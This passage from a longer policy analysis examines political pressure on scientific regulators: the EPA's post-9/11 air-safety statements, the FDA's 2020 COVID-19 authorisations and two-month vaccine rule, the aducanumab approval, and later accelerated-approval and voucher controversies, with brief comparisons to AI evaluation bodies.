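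The record for residents and office workers is harder to interpret. In 2009 Robert Brackbill and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that about 10% of adults in a large registry of exposed people had developed asthma since the attack, with the highest rates among those caught in the dense dust cloud or working on the rubble. The registry included residents and passers-by as well as rescuers, but many had volunteered to join and reported their own diagnoses, so the figure may be too high. A federal health programme for survivors and responders had more than 130,000 members by 2025. It covers many cancers, but some would have occurred anyway, and those caused by asbestos can take several decades to appear. No one knows how many people fell ill because they believed Whitman, and a telephone poll indicated that the public did not believe the air was safe.

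Indoor dust was probably the most avoidable danger. The EPA left it to the city until February 2002. By then many residents had moved back, and a survey found that most had not followed the recommended cleaning procedures. The advice to hire professionals might have helped some of them. After the Inspector General's report, the EPA set up an expert panel on the remaining contamination but disbanded it after 20 months, according to critics quoted in American City & County's *Critics*.

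In September 2016 Whitman told the Guardian she was very sorry that people were sick and dying, and sorry if she and the EPA had contributed to it. She added that they had done their best with the knowledge they had. The apology was decent but conditional, and her defence didn't address the investigators' main criticism, that her statement on 18 September 2001 went beyond what she knew at the time.

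### Repetition and editing

British ministers repeated one part of the Southwood report and left out its caveat. The full report had been public since February 1989, so a journalist or MP could have checked Thompson's answer against it the same afternoon. In New York, the caveats were removed before the 16 September release was published, so readers had no original to compare it with. They learned about the Water Street sentence almost two years later, from investigators who could demand the drafts.

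The Food Standards Agency's power to publish would therefore have helped more in New York than in Britain. An EPA office with that power could have released its own assessment of the dust even if the White House objected. In Britain, the government had published Southwood's warning, but nobody had the standing to correct ministers each time they left it out. Southwood's working party had finished its work, and MAFF was the source of the misleading summaries. A permanent agency can issue corrections if it is willing to displease the minister.

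Neither remedy helps if the assessors soften the text themselves, as Phillips found advisers had done. Assessors may do this because they expect a frank statement of uncertainty to frighten people or make them less trusting. Researchers have since tested that expectation in experiments.

Both kinds of loss can happen to an AI evaluator. Headlines about the AI Security Institute's November 2026 letter left out a caveat, but readers could soon find it in the letter itself. If CAISSI removed a sentence from an evaluation before publication at a White House official's request, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare with the published one.

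## The US drug regulator in the pandemic year 2020

In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell, made three urgent decisions about COVID-19 while the White House pressed it for good news. It said beforehand what data it wanted only for the third, on vaccines. Neither the British agriculture ministry nor the EPA had said in advance what evidence would justify telling people they were safe. Unlike the American and British AI evaluators, the FDA issues verdicts, and companies have to obey them.

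### Emergency use authorisation

Ordinary FDA approval requires substantial evidence that a drug works, normally from well-controlled clinical trials. For a vaccine, the agency generally also wants at least six months of safety follow-up, according to *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* by Krause and Gruber (2020), who ran the FDA's vaccine office.

In a declared emergency, the FDA can instead grant an *emergency use authorisation*, which temporarily allows an unapproved product or a new use of an approved one. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) sets out the four legal conditions. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. The evidence as a whole must make it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", and its known and potential benefits must outweigh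 its known and potential risks.

"May be effective" is a low standard. The law requires data from controlled trials only "if available", so laboratory results and a small clinical report can be enough. That makes sense when patients are dying and nobody has finished a trial, as long as the agency withdraws the authorisation if the product turns out not to work. But the phrase is so vague that officials who want to authorise a product can easily argue that it qualifies.

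### Hydroxychloroquine

On 19 March 2020 President Trump said that hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, "could be a game changer". Nine days later the FDA authorised it and its close relative chloroquine for hospital patients with COVID-19 who could not join a clinical trial.

The FDA (2020) later said it had relied on laboratory evidence that the drugs acted against the virus at concentrations that seemed achievable in people, and on two clinical reports. A brief Chinese report on 100 patients claimed improvement compared with an unspecified control group. French researchers reported that the amount of virus fell over six days in 20 treated patients, but they had not assigned patients to treatment at random. None of this evidence showed that the drugs saved lives. The authorisation letter noted that some countries recommended them on "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data", as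 quoted in Pharmacy Times' *FDA Grants Emergency Use Authorization to Antimalaria Drugs for Treating COVID-19*.

The authorisation covered only supplies from the national stockpile, and doctors could already prescribe approved versions for COVID-19 on their own judgement (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Hydroxychloroquine prescriptions rose nearly 2,000% in March, but the FDA acted only three days before the month ended, so the president's praise probably contributed more to the rise than the authorisation did.

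The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days. Its pharmacologists had found that earlier papers wrongly compared the drug's total concentration in the lungs with its concentration in the fluid around infected cells, instead of comparing only the free drug in each. On the corrected comparison, the authorised doses were far too weak to stop the virus, and strong enough doses would have been toxic. A randomised trial of 150 patients also found no difference in how many cleared the virus with or without the drug.

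The most important new evidence came from RECOVERY, a large British trial. Of the 1,542 hospital patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine, 25.7% died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 who received usual care. CIDRAP's *FDA revokes emergency use for hydroxychloroquine, chloroquine* describes a separate trial in which the drug did not prevent COVID-19 in American and Canadian volunteers exposed to infected people. Doctors had also reported serious heart problems in patients taking it.

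White House officials kept pushing for the drug, as shown in emails obtained by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led House panel that reported in August 2022. Steven Hatfill, an adviser to the trade official Peter Navarro, drafted a new request for authorisation and chose a Detroit hospital system to submit it, so that it would not appear to come from the White House. The FDA refused the request in August 2020. By then the agency could cite randomised trials, which made refusal much easier to defend than it would have been in March.

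### Convalescent plasma and "35 out of 100"

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, and it may contain antibodies that help new patients. From April 2020 the Mayo Clinic ran a government-backed programme that gave it to tens of thousands of Americans with COVID-19. The programme had no untreated group, so researchers could only compare patients who happened to receive plasma rich in antibodies with those who received plasma containing few.

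On 12 August an official in the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, asked the agency to authorise plasma. Francis Collins, the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and other scientists thought the evidence too weak, so the FDA gathered more. Trump reportedly wanted a decision by Friday 21 August, before the Republican convention opened on Monday. On Saturday he accused the "deep state" at the FDA of delaying vaccines and treatments until after the election, and on Sunday the FDA authorised plasma.

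The record is less clearly damning than the timing. On the Friday, Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and blood products, told the commissioner, Stephen Hahn, that he expected a new analysis by Sunday. He sent the result on Saturday evening. The president's deadline may have hurried the work, but the agency did not simply abandon it.

FDA's *Clinical Memorandum* (2020) reported no overall difference in seven-day survival between patients who received high-antibody plasma and those who received low-antibody plasma. Differences appeared only in subgroups, one of which analysts had defined after seeing the data. The reviewer concluded that plasma met the "may be effective" standard, but that randomised trials were still necessary. The memo also noted that FDA staff had done part of the analysis in the application they were judging.

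At a White House press conference that Sunday, Hahn announced a 35% improvement in survival, which he said meant that of "100 people who are sick with COVID-19, 35 would have been saved". FactCheck.org's *Trump, Hahn Mischaracterize Data on COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* (2020) identifies the Mayo Clinic's preliminary paper as one likely source of the figure. The first row below gives that paper's numbers, and the other two come from the FDA memo.

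| Patients compared | Died within 7 days, low-antibody plasma | Died within 7 days, high-antibody plasma | Fewer deaths per 100 patients | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic patients with measured plasma | 13.7% | 8.9% | 4.8 | 35% |
| Patients not on a breathing tube | 14% | 11% | 3 | 21% |
| The same, but under 80 and within 72 hours of diagnosis | 11.3% | 6.3% | 5 | 44% |

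The 35% is the 4.8-percentage-point difference between the two groups' death rates divided by the higher rate, 13.7%. Deaths were about a third lower in one group than in the other, or roughly five fewer per 100 patients. Hahn overstated the benefit about sevenfold. On these data, plasma couldn't have saved 35 patients out of 100, because only about 14 would otherwise have died.

Both groups had received plasma, so even the figure of five in 100 did not measure plasma's effect. Doctors also did not assign the stronger plasma at random. As the programme went on, antibody levels rose, but patients also became younger and healthier and more of them received the drug remdesivir, so some of the difference may have had nothing to do with antibodies. The difference also shrank with time. In the Mayo paper, *Effect of Convalescent Plasma on Mortality among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19*, the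 adjusted reduction in mortality was 35% at seven days and 23% at 30 days.

It isn't certain where Hahn's number came from. In an email, Marks attributed a 35% improvement to the subgroup in the last row of the table, but the improvement calculated from the memo's figures is 44%. The FDA told the New York Times that the number came from a 30-day survival graph, and a senior author of the Mayo study did not know its origin. When officials can choose among several subgroups and time periods after the results are in, they can usually find a number that suits their purpose.

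The next day, Hahn tweeted that the criticism was "entirely justified" and that he should have described a relative reduction in risk, not an absolute one. He later told the Select Subcommittee that he had not cleared the apology through the usual channels. Health Policy Watch's *US Food And Drug Administration Commissioner Walks Back Claims On Plasma Treatment* reports that Eric Topol, a prominent cardiologist, objected that Hahn still had not retracted the claim about 35 lives. Trump, who had said plasma was "proven" to cut deaths by 35%, did not correct his statement. The health department then told the FDA to cancel the contract of the consultant who had advised Hahn to apologise.

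On 1 September an NIH (2020) panel pointed out that no adequate randomised trial had shown plasma to be safe and effective. The later trials were mostly disappointing. Villa's *Clinical Memorandum*, a review for the FDA in early 2021, reports that the RECOVERY trial stopped recruiting for its plasma comparison after finding no significant difference in deaths among 10,406 patients. But a small Argentine trial gave high-antibody plasma to older people within three days of their first symptoms, and 16% developed severe breathing problems, compared with 31% on placebo. The FDA withdrew its authorisation for low-antibody plasma and kept it for high-antibody plasma given early. Its August judgement that plasma "may be effective" therefore held up in part, which shows that the phrase had committed the agency to little.

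### The two-month rule

A vaccine posed a different problem, because the government would offer it to millions of healthy people. By September, three companies had begun final-stage trials in the United States, and Trump was telling supporters that a vaccine might arrive before the election on 3 November.

The FDA wanted companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for at least two months after the last dose before applying for authorisation. It also wanted the vaccine to prevent at least 50% of cases, with the lower end of the margin of error above 30%. It looked for about five or more severe cases in the placebo group, enough to check that the vaccine was not making the disease worse.

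Krause and Gruber gave two reasons for the two months of follow-up. Harmful reactions plausibly linked to vaccines generally start within six weeks, so two months would leave time for them to appear and for doctors to investigate them. The first wave of antibodies peaks within two to four weeks, so if a trial stopped then, researchers might mistake brief protection for lasting protection. Krause and Gruber acknowledged that some of the vaccines used technology that no licensed vaccine had used, which was an argument for waiting longer. The World Health Organization had proposed three months of follow-up on efficacy. Two months was a compromise between these concerns and the need to act quickly while the pandemic was killing people every day.

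The rule practically ruled out authorizing a vaccine before the election. Pfizer's trial began on 27 July and gave the second dose three weeks after the first, so even the earliest volunteers would not reach two months of follow-up until mid-October. The median volunteer had joined later and would not reach it until November.

Hahn told the Select Subcommittee that the FDA had chosen the two-month figure in the summer and told the companies about it informally. In September the agency sent its written guidance to the health department and the White House for clearance. Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, and others objected to the figure. On 23 September Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House "may or may not approve it". Hahn resisted changes, partly because the press would report them and public confidence would fall further. In Stars and Stripes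 (2022) he says he "totally supported the science and the clinical data behind it".

FDA staff then found another way to publish the criterion. The agency's outside vaccine advisers were due to meet on 22 October, and the FDA routinely posts briefing papers before such meetings. In an appendix to these papers, Marks's centre summarised its advice to companies and included the two-month sentence word for word. The FDA posted the papers on 6 October. Hahn told the White House beforehand but did not ask permission. Later that day Meadows called to say the formal guidance was approved, and the agency issued it within hours of posting the papers (RAPS, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*, 2020).

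Two unnamed administration officials denied that anyone had blocked the guidance and said it had simply completed its review, according to KUNC's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020). Emails from the time make that hard to believe. On 29 September Marks complained that the "ambiguity" was causing more problems than a decision either way would, and suggested deciding by the end of the day whether the guidance was dead. Trump called the published version "another political hit job".

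### From trial results to authorisation

On 9 November Pfizer and its partner BioNTech announced that their vaccine was more than 90% effective, and they applied for authorisation on 20 November, once they had the two months of safety data. In the final analysis, 170 participants had caught COVID-19 at least a week after their second dose, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The groups were almost equal in size, so the vaccine had prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8/162), far above the FDA's minimum. Of ten severe cases after the first dose, nine were in the placebo group.

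The guidance had also promised an open meeting of the outside advisers before any authorisation, with the data online at least two full business days earlier. On 10 December the advisers discussed the application in public for most of a day, then voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 16 and over. Some of those who voted no objected mainly to including 16- and 17-year-olds, on whom there was little data. The FDA does not have to follow such votes, and six months later it overrode its advisers on an Alzheimer's drug.

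That evening Hahn told Meadows that the agency had decided to authorise the vaccine. The next morning Trump tweeted at Hahn to get the vaccines out "NOW", and the Washington Post reported that Meadows had told Hahn to resign if the authorisation did not come by the end of the day. The FDA authorised the vaccine that night. Hahn said at the time that the report misrepresented the call. In 2022 he told the Select Subcommittee that Meadows had made an unfinished remark that might have been about Hahn's job, then hung up when Hahn asked him to clarify. The agency had already made the scientific decision, so any threat could have changed the timing by only hours.

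### What the polls can show

After the plasma episode, KFF (2020), a health research organisation, polled 1,199 adults by telephone between 28 August and 3 September. It found that 62% worried that pressure from the Trump administration would make the FDA rush a vaccine, including 85% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans. It also found that 39% thought the FDA paid too much attention to politics when it reviewed treatments. The Miami Herald (2020) reported that 54% said they would not want a free vaccine if the agency approved it before the election, while 42% said they would.

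Willingness to be vaccinated then recovered. The share of adults who told the Pew Research Center they would definitely or probably take a vaccine rose from 51% in a survey of 10,093 people on 8 to 13 September to 60% in a survey of 12,648 on 18 to 29 November. In early December, about seven in ten of the 1,676 adults in another KFF poll trusted the FDA to provide reliable information about a vaccine.

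These polls can't show that the two-month rule raised public confidence. Between the two Pew surveys, the country held an election and two companies announced vaccines that were about 95% effective, and either event alone could have raised the figure. Pew also asked about taking a vaccine, which people may do without trusting the regulator. KFF asked about trust in December but had asked about political pressure earlier, so its answers don't measure a change. The polls do show that, when the White House was holding back the guidance, many Americans already doubted that the FDA could resist political pressure, so Hahn's fear that a weaker rule would damage confidence was reasonable.

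### Did waiting cost lives?

More than 3,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 by January 2021, so any avoidable delay was serious. Pfizer announced its result 11 days before it applied for authorization, and part of that wait was for safety data. The delay may have been longer, because Pfizer had originally planned to look at the results after 32 cases. It dropped that plan after discussions with the FDA and had 94 cases by the time it looked. Pfizer also had less to gain from an early answer while the FDA's two-month rule on safety data was in force.

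Supporters of the rule can reply that supply was short. Only about three million Americans received a first dose by the end of December, and authorising the vaccine earlier would not have sped up production. The FDA also spent three weeks reviewing the application, which was longer than the 11-day wait, and Britain finished its own review nine days sooner. An earlier authorisation could also have led to fewer vaccinations over the following months, if most of the 54% who told pollsters they would refuse a pre-election vaccine had meant it. But poll answers about a hypothetical vaccine are weak evidence of whether people would accept a real one from their doctor.

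Even if these replies are right, waiting still did some harm. Several thousand nursing-home residents were dying each week in December, and some of the first doses went to them. The FDA justified its rule by the need to protect healthy people, for whom even a rare side effect might outweigh the benefit. For an 85-year-old in a nursing home during an outbreak, the risk of waiting was much greater. Her *R* in the cost-ratio threshold was therefore lower, and a separate rule with shorter follow-up for such patients would have been defensible. But the trials included few very frail people, so the FDA would have had the least data on those vaccinated first.

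Two months of follow-up also could not rule out rare harms. Pfizer's main safety analysis included about 19,000 vaccine recipients, roughly half of whom had been followed for two months. By the rule of three, if none of those 9,500 people suffered a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,200. Doctors did not recognise until 2021, after millions of doses, that the vaccine occasionally caused heart inflammation in young men. The two-month rule was good at catching common reactions that took weeks to develop, and Krause and Gruber never claimed it would replace monitoring after authorisation.

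### Why the rule was harder to bend

Officials had the plasma data before they had decided what would count as success. They could search subgroups for an encouraging difference, and the "may be effective" standard was vague enough to accept one. For the vaccine, companies and staff knew the test before anyone knew the results. Nobody could adjust the two-month requirement to favour a particular product without the press noticing, and checking whether a trial had met it took little more than counting days. The White House therefore had to attack the requirement publicly, when most people already suspected the administration of rushing.

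The guidance was not legally binding, so the FDA could have departed from it. But it was public, and nine vaccine companies had already pledged to apply only after a final-stage trial showed their product was safe and effective. Anyone who lowered the standard would have had to explain why. In the American AI testing scheme, the threshold is classified, so officials could lower it without outsiders finding out.

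The rule was most vulnerable before the FDA published it. It survived partly because the FDA had a regular occasion to publish scientific papers, and senior staff were willing to use it. Hahn later told the Select Subcommittee that the government should seriously consider making the FDA independent of the health department, which had the power to reverse the FDA's scientific decisions.

The FDA also never had to apply the rule to a close case. A vaccine with 95% efficacy would probably have been authorised under almost any standard, while the evidence for plasma was weak from the start. If the trial had shown 48% efficacy in October, the FDA would have had to turn down a vaccine that might still have saved many lives, while the president and perhaps much of the public demanded an exception.

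## The approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab

While the FDA was defending its vaccine rule, it was also reviewing aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug with much more ambiguous results. This time it departed from its own published guidance and approved the drug.

Aducanumab, which the American company Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believed that amyloid drives the disease and that clearing it should therefore slow a patient's decline. More than six million Americans had Alzheimer's, and the FDA had not approved a new drug for it since 2003.

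### Two trials, two results

In 2015 Biogen began two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with more than 1,600 patients with early Alzheimer's. Patients received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo every four weeks for about a year and a half. To measure their decline, a clinician interviewed each patient and someone who knew the patient well, then rated six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). The ratings add up to a score between 0 and 18.

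In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials for futility. A planned interim analysis had predicted that neither would succeed. According to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, it pooled the data from the two trials, which makes sense only if the drug has about the same effect in both. In October Biogen announced that, with more data, the high dose had worked in EMERGE after all. The final high-dose results appear in *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease*:

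| Trial | Difference from placebo, in points | 95% confidence interval | Rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | −0.39 | −0.69 to −0.09 | 22% slower |
| ENGAGE | +0.03 | −0.26 to +0.33 | 2% faster |

*Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that in EMERGE, patients on placebo worsened by 1.74 points and those on the high dose by 1.35. The low dose did not clearly beat placebo in either trial, so the drug succeeded in one of four comparisons.

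Combining the two high-dose results gives a rough estimate of 0.18 points of benefit, with a 95% interval from a benefit of 0.39 to a harm of 0.03, which would not be statistically significant. The trials differ by 0.42 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 20. Chance may therefore have made the drug look better than it is in EMERGE, or worse than it is in ENGAGE, but these numbers alone aren't enough to tell which.

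Biogen attributed the trials' different results to dosing. It had changed the protocol during the trials so that more patients could reach the full dose, but fewer ENGAGE patients benefited from the change because they had enrolled earlier. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that 29% of patients reached full dosing in EMERGE and 22% in ENGAGE. ENGAGE patients who received at least 14 high doses also seemed to do about as well as those in EMERGE. The explanation is plausible, and another trial could have tested it, but Biogen found it after seeing the results, and patients who can tolerate 14 high doses may differ from those who can't.

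Even the better result, a difference of 0.39 points, was smaller than common estimates of the smallest change that matters to a patient on this scale, which are between one and two points. Supporters reply that those estimates apply to one person's change, whereas 0.39 is an average over hundreds of people. They also argue that the benefit of a slower decline could add up over the years, but the trials were too short to show whether it would.

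The side effects were much clearer. Brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in 41% of patients on the high dose, compared with 10% on placebo. About a quarter of the affected high-dose patients, or roughly one in ten of everyone on that dose, had symptoms such as headache, confusion or dizziness. A few cases were serious. The side effects also made the benefit harder to measure, because the score depended on interviews with patients and relatives, and those who learned of the swelling could guess that the patient was on the real drug.

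### A working group with the company

Two months after Biogen stopped the trials, its head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the data at a conference in Philadelphia with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. At a formal meeting in June 2019, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data in a joint working group.

Congressional investigators later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the following year. The total is unknown because the FDA did not keep a full record. Biogen kept the notes of the working-group meetings and emailed them to the agency, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees. Their 18-month inquiry drew on more than 500,000 pages of documents.

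Regulators often advise companies, which would otherwise waste time and patients on badly designed trials. But here the FDA's staff were helping to build the case that they would then judge. Dunn thought EMERGE might be "a home run", but the agency's statisticians disagreed. In September 2019 their reviewer concluded that Biogen had not provided substantial evidence that the drug worked. From about October, after they had raised concerns, nobody invited the statisticians to further working-group meetings.

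The statisticians were also left out of most of the work on the briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers. The agency and the company normally write separate documents, but Dunn's office and Biogen wrote a joint one. The FDA had previously done this only for nine cancer drugs on which its staff agreed. At one point the FDA asked Biogen to move an agency-drafted paragraph into the company's own section. The statisticians received a draft two or three days before their comments were due, and the finished text gave more weight to the case for approval.

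The FDA's internal review in 2021 found the contacts with Biogen unusual but appropriate, given how badly patients needed a treatment. It found the joint document inappropriate because the FDA's own staff had disagreed strongly. The conclusion about the contacts is generous, since the FDA agreed to the working group before anyone had done the analysis that made EMERGE look promising.

### The advisers' question and the agency's answer

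On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether it was reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug worked, in light of the other data. Ten of the 11 voted no and one was uncertain. During the meeting, Dunn told the advisers that the agency was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit.

The FDA was still considering ordinary approval until 7 April 2021, when an internal expert council also gave unfavourable feedback. Officials then turned to *accelerated approval*, which the FDA introduced in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while they waited for trials to finish. Under this route, a company can show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a substitute measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict that patients will live longer or function better, instead of showing that benefit directly. The verdict is conditional, because the company must then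 run a confirmatory trial and the FDA may withdraw the drug if that trial fails.

The surrogate for aducanumab was amyloid plaque, which the drug undoubtedly reduced. Under accelerated approval, the FDA therefore no longer needed to resolve the conflict between the trials. But it needed good reason to think that less plaque would mean slower decline, and it had written in its own February 2018 guidance that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" of that. The ENGAGE trial was evidence against that link, because the drug reduced plaque there too, yet patients taking it declined as fast as those on placebo.

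The FDA did not put the new question to its outside advisers or its internal council. At a meeting on 26 April, the director of the statistics office dissented, saying the evidence was insufficient for any kind of approval. The heads of several other offices supported accelerated approval, including Peter Marks, the vaccine chief who had published the two-month rule. Two days later the FDA raised accelerated approval with Biogen, and on 7 June it approved the drug.

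Three of the advisers resigned within days of the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The FDA was entitled to overrule its advisers, but it had never asked them about the plaque argument, so it could not claim their support for that argument or answer their objections to it.

The FDA also approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only early cases. The FDA had suggested the broad wording, and Biogen accepted it despite worries among its staff that it could damage the company's credibility. A month later, after protests from doctors, the FDA narrowed the label to patients like those in the trials.

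### Europe, Medicare and the end of sales

In December 2021, the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing the drug that the FDA had approved. It found that the main trials conflicted, that nobody had established a link between clearing amyloid and helping patients, and that brain scans raised doubts about safety. Biogen asked for a re-examination but withdrew its application in April 2022, before the committee had finished. Both regulators had the same two trials, but the European committee required evidence of benefit to patients, while the FDA had switched to an approval route that did not.

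Several large US hospitals and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer the drug. Biogen had hoped for as much as $18 billion a year in sales, but sold $3 million worth in 2021. In December of that year it halved the drug's price from $56,000 a year. Biogen had expected Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to cover more than 85% of patients, but in April 2022 Medicare decided to pay only for people enrolled in approved studies, which removed most of the market.

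The FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to complete the confirmatory trial. In January 2024 the company announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness. Without that trial, the question on which the approval depended, whether the drug helps patients, will probably never be answered.

### The case for approval

The FDA's best argument is that it had new evidence. It told the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees that it had relied on results from three drugs that clear amyloid. Some of these results arrived after the November meeting. A mid-sized trial of Eli Lilly's donanemab, whose results were announced in January 2021, had linked falling plaque to slower decline. This was a respectable reason to reconsider plaque, but also a good reason to call the advisers back. After the congressional report,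 the FDA told Good Morning America that it had based its decision on a scientific evaluation of the data and had already started making changes consistent with the committees' recommendations.

Patients argued that someone in the early stages of Alzheimer's may lose the ability to live independently within a few years and cannot wait until 2029 for a trial result. For that person, refusing a drug that works would be a very harmful false alarm, so *R* is low. The Alzheimer's Association, the main American patient charity, campaigned for approval on these grounds, though it called the price unacceptable. On this view, the FDA should describe the uncertainty and let patients decide with their doctors.

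Patients were divided on this argument. It is strong for those who understand the odds, but official approval makes the odds look better than they are, particularly when the label covers people nobody had studied. Approval also burdens other people. Biogen calculated that Aduhelm could cost Medicare $12 billion in one year, and approval can make patients less willing to join placebo-controlled trials of drugs that might work better.

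Later drugs have made plaque look like a better surrogate than it did in 2021. In a trial of 1,795 people, lecanemab, which Biogen developed with Eisai, slowed decline by about 27%, or 0.45 points on the same scale (95% interval 0.23 to 0.67). It received ordinary approval in July 2023, after a new panel of advisers unanimously agreed that the trial confirmed a benefit. Donanemab was approved a year later. But Roche's gantenerumab, another anti-amyloid antibody, failed in two large trials in 2022.

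Clearing plaque therefore probably does slow the disease a little, at least when a drug clears enough of it. Dunn and his colleagues may have been right about the biology, and aducanumab may have worked. But the FDA still lacked convincing evidence for the drug it approved, and lecanemab's good results don't explain why ENGAGE failed. Waiting for better evidence was also feasible, since an ordinary trial of lecanemab gave a clear answer within about two years of aducanumab's approval.

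### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The FDA approved aducanumab on the last day of its review period, which it had extended by three months. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the agency fees in exchange for timely decisions, and by 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new applications within 10 months. At that time the fees paid for about half of its new drug reviews, so missing the deadlines could be expensive.

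In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs approved at other times. Of the drugs approved close to the deadline, 14% later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest.

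The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. An official quoted in Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, leaving few others for comparison. Carpenter conceded that his team had missed four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records omitted many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

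The correction reduced the ratio to three from nearly five. These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few drugs changes the result a good deal. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 to 18 percentage points.

The dispute continued when Carpenter and others extended the analysis. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reran it with more explanatory variables and data they considered cleaner, and found the link neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had challenged the original paper, so he was defending his employer, but his group's concern about confounding is fair. Reviewers can finish quickly with a drug that raises no doubts, while a troubling one may keep them busy until the deadline and might have caused more harm however long the FDA had taken.

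Both sides accept that approvals bunch up just before deadlines. I think the evidence justifies suspicion of these last-minute decisions, but doesn't prove that the deadline causes the harm. The same worry applies to AI evaluators, who have at most 30 days under the American testing scheme and often less elsewhere.

### Conditional approval since aducanumab

A company with a conditional approval has little reason to hurry with a trial that could end its sales. In September 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted since 1992 still had unfinished confirmatory trials, about a third of them past their original completion date. Even a failed trial may not end sales quickly. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until April 2023.

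Congress responded in December 2022 with a law that lets the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval and simplifies the process for withdrawing approval. These powers would have helped with aducanumab, which went on sale before its confirmatory trial had begun, but they don't address the problem of a poorly chosen surrogate endpoint.

That problem arose again in 2023 with Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. According to the National Center for Health Research, an advocacy group critical of the decision, FDA reviewers said the surrogate was not reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but Marks urged the advisers to be flexible. The group also pointed out that Sarepta had three earlier drugs with accelerated approval and had not completed a confirmatory trial for any of them.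 One trial, due by November 2020, had started only that July.

The FDA approved Elevidys in 2023 for boys aged four and five. Its confirmatory trial missed its main goal that autumn, but in 2024 Marks overruled his reviewers and extended the approval to older patients, including some who could no longer walk. Two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment in 2025, and in November the FDA restricted the treatment to patients who can still walk. Families with no other treatment and officials who sympathised with them were enough to bring about these approvals without a push from politicians.

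### Vouchers and an agency without a commissioner

Politics has become harder to separate from the FDA's work since 2025. Marks left that March after the health department told him to resign or be fired. He accused Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. of wanting subservience rather than truth. In November Richard Pazdur, the agency's leading cancer regulator, took over its drug centre and announced his retirement three weeks later. He had reportedly questioned the legality of a new fast-review scheme.

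Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, had launched that scheme, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, in June 2025. A voucher was meant to shorten a drug's review from 10–12 months to one or two. To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities, including affordability and US manufacturing. Critics suspected favouritism towards companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering prices (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*).

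The legal standard for approval did not change, and the responsible FDA centre still made the final decision. By November 2026, the agency had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, and no public evidence shows that it approved any of them because of politics. But a faster review is worth a great deal to a company even if the verdict stays the same, and a drug's price has no bearing on whether it works. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's office of new drugs, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. The timeline is also far shorter than the deadlines Carpenter studied, and it will take years to find out whether these drugs have more safety problems.

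The voucher programme may already be over. Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has issued no vouchers since. Reuters reported on 12 November that the agency had shelved the programme, although the health department said it was continuing. McGovern writes that career scientists are again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still under review. That is probably good for the agency's independence, but it happened because one commissioner left, and another could reverse it.

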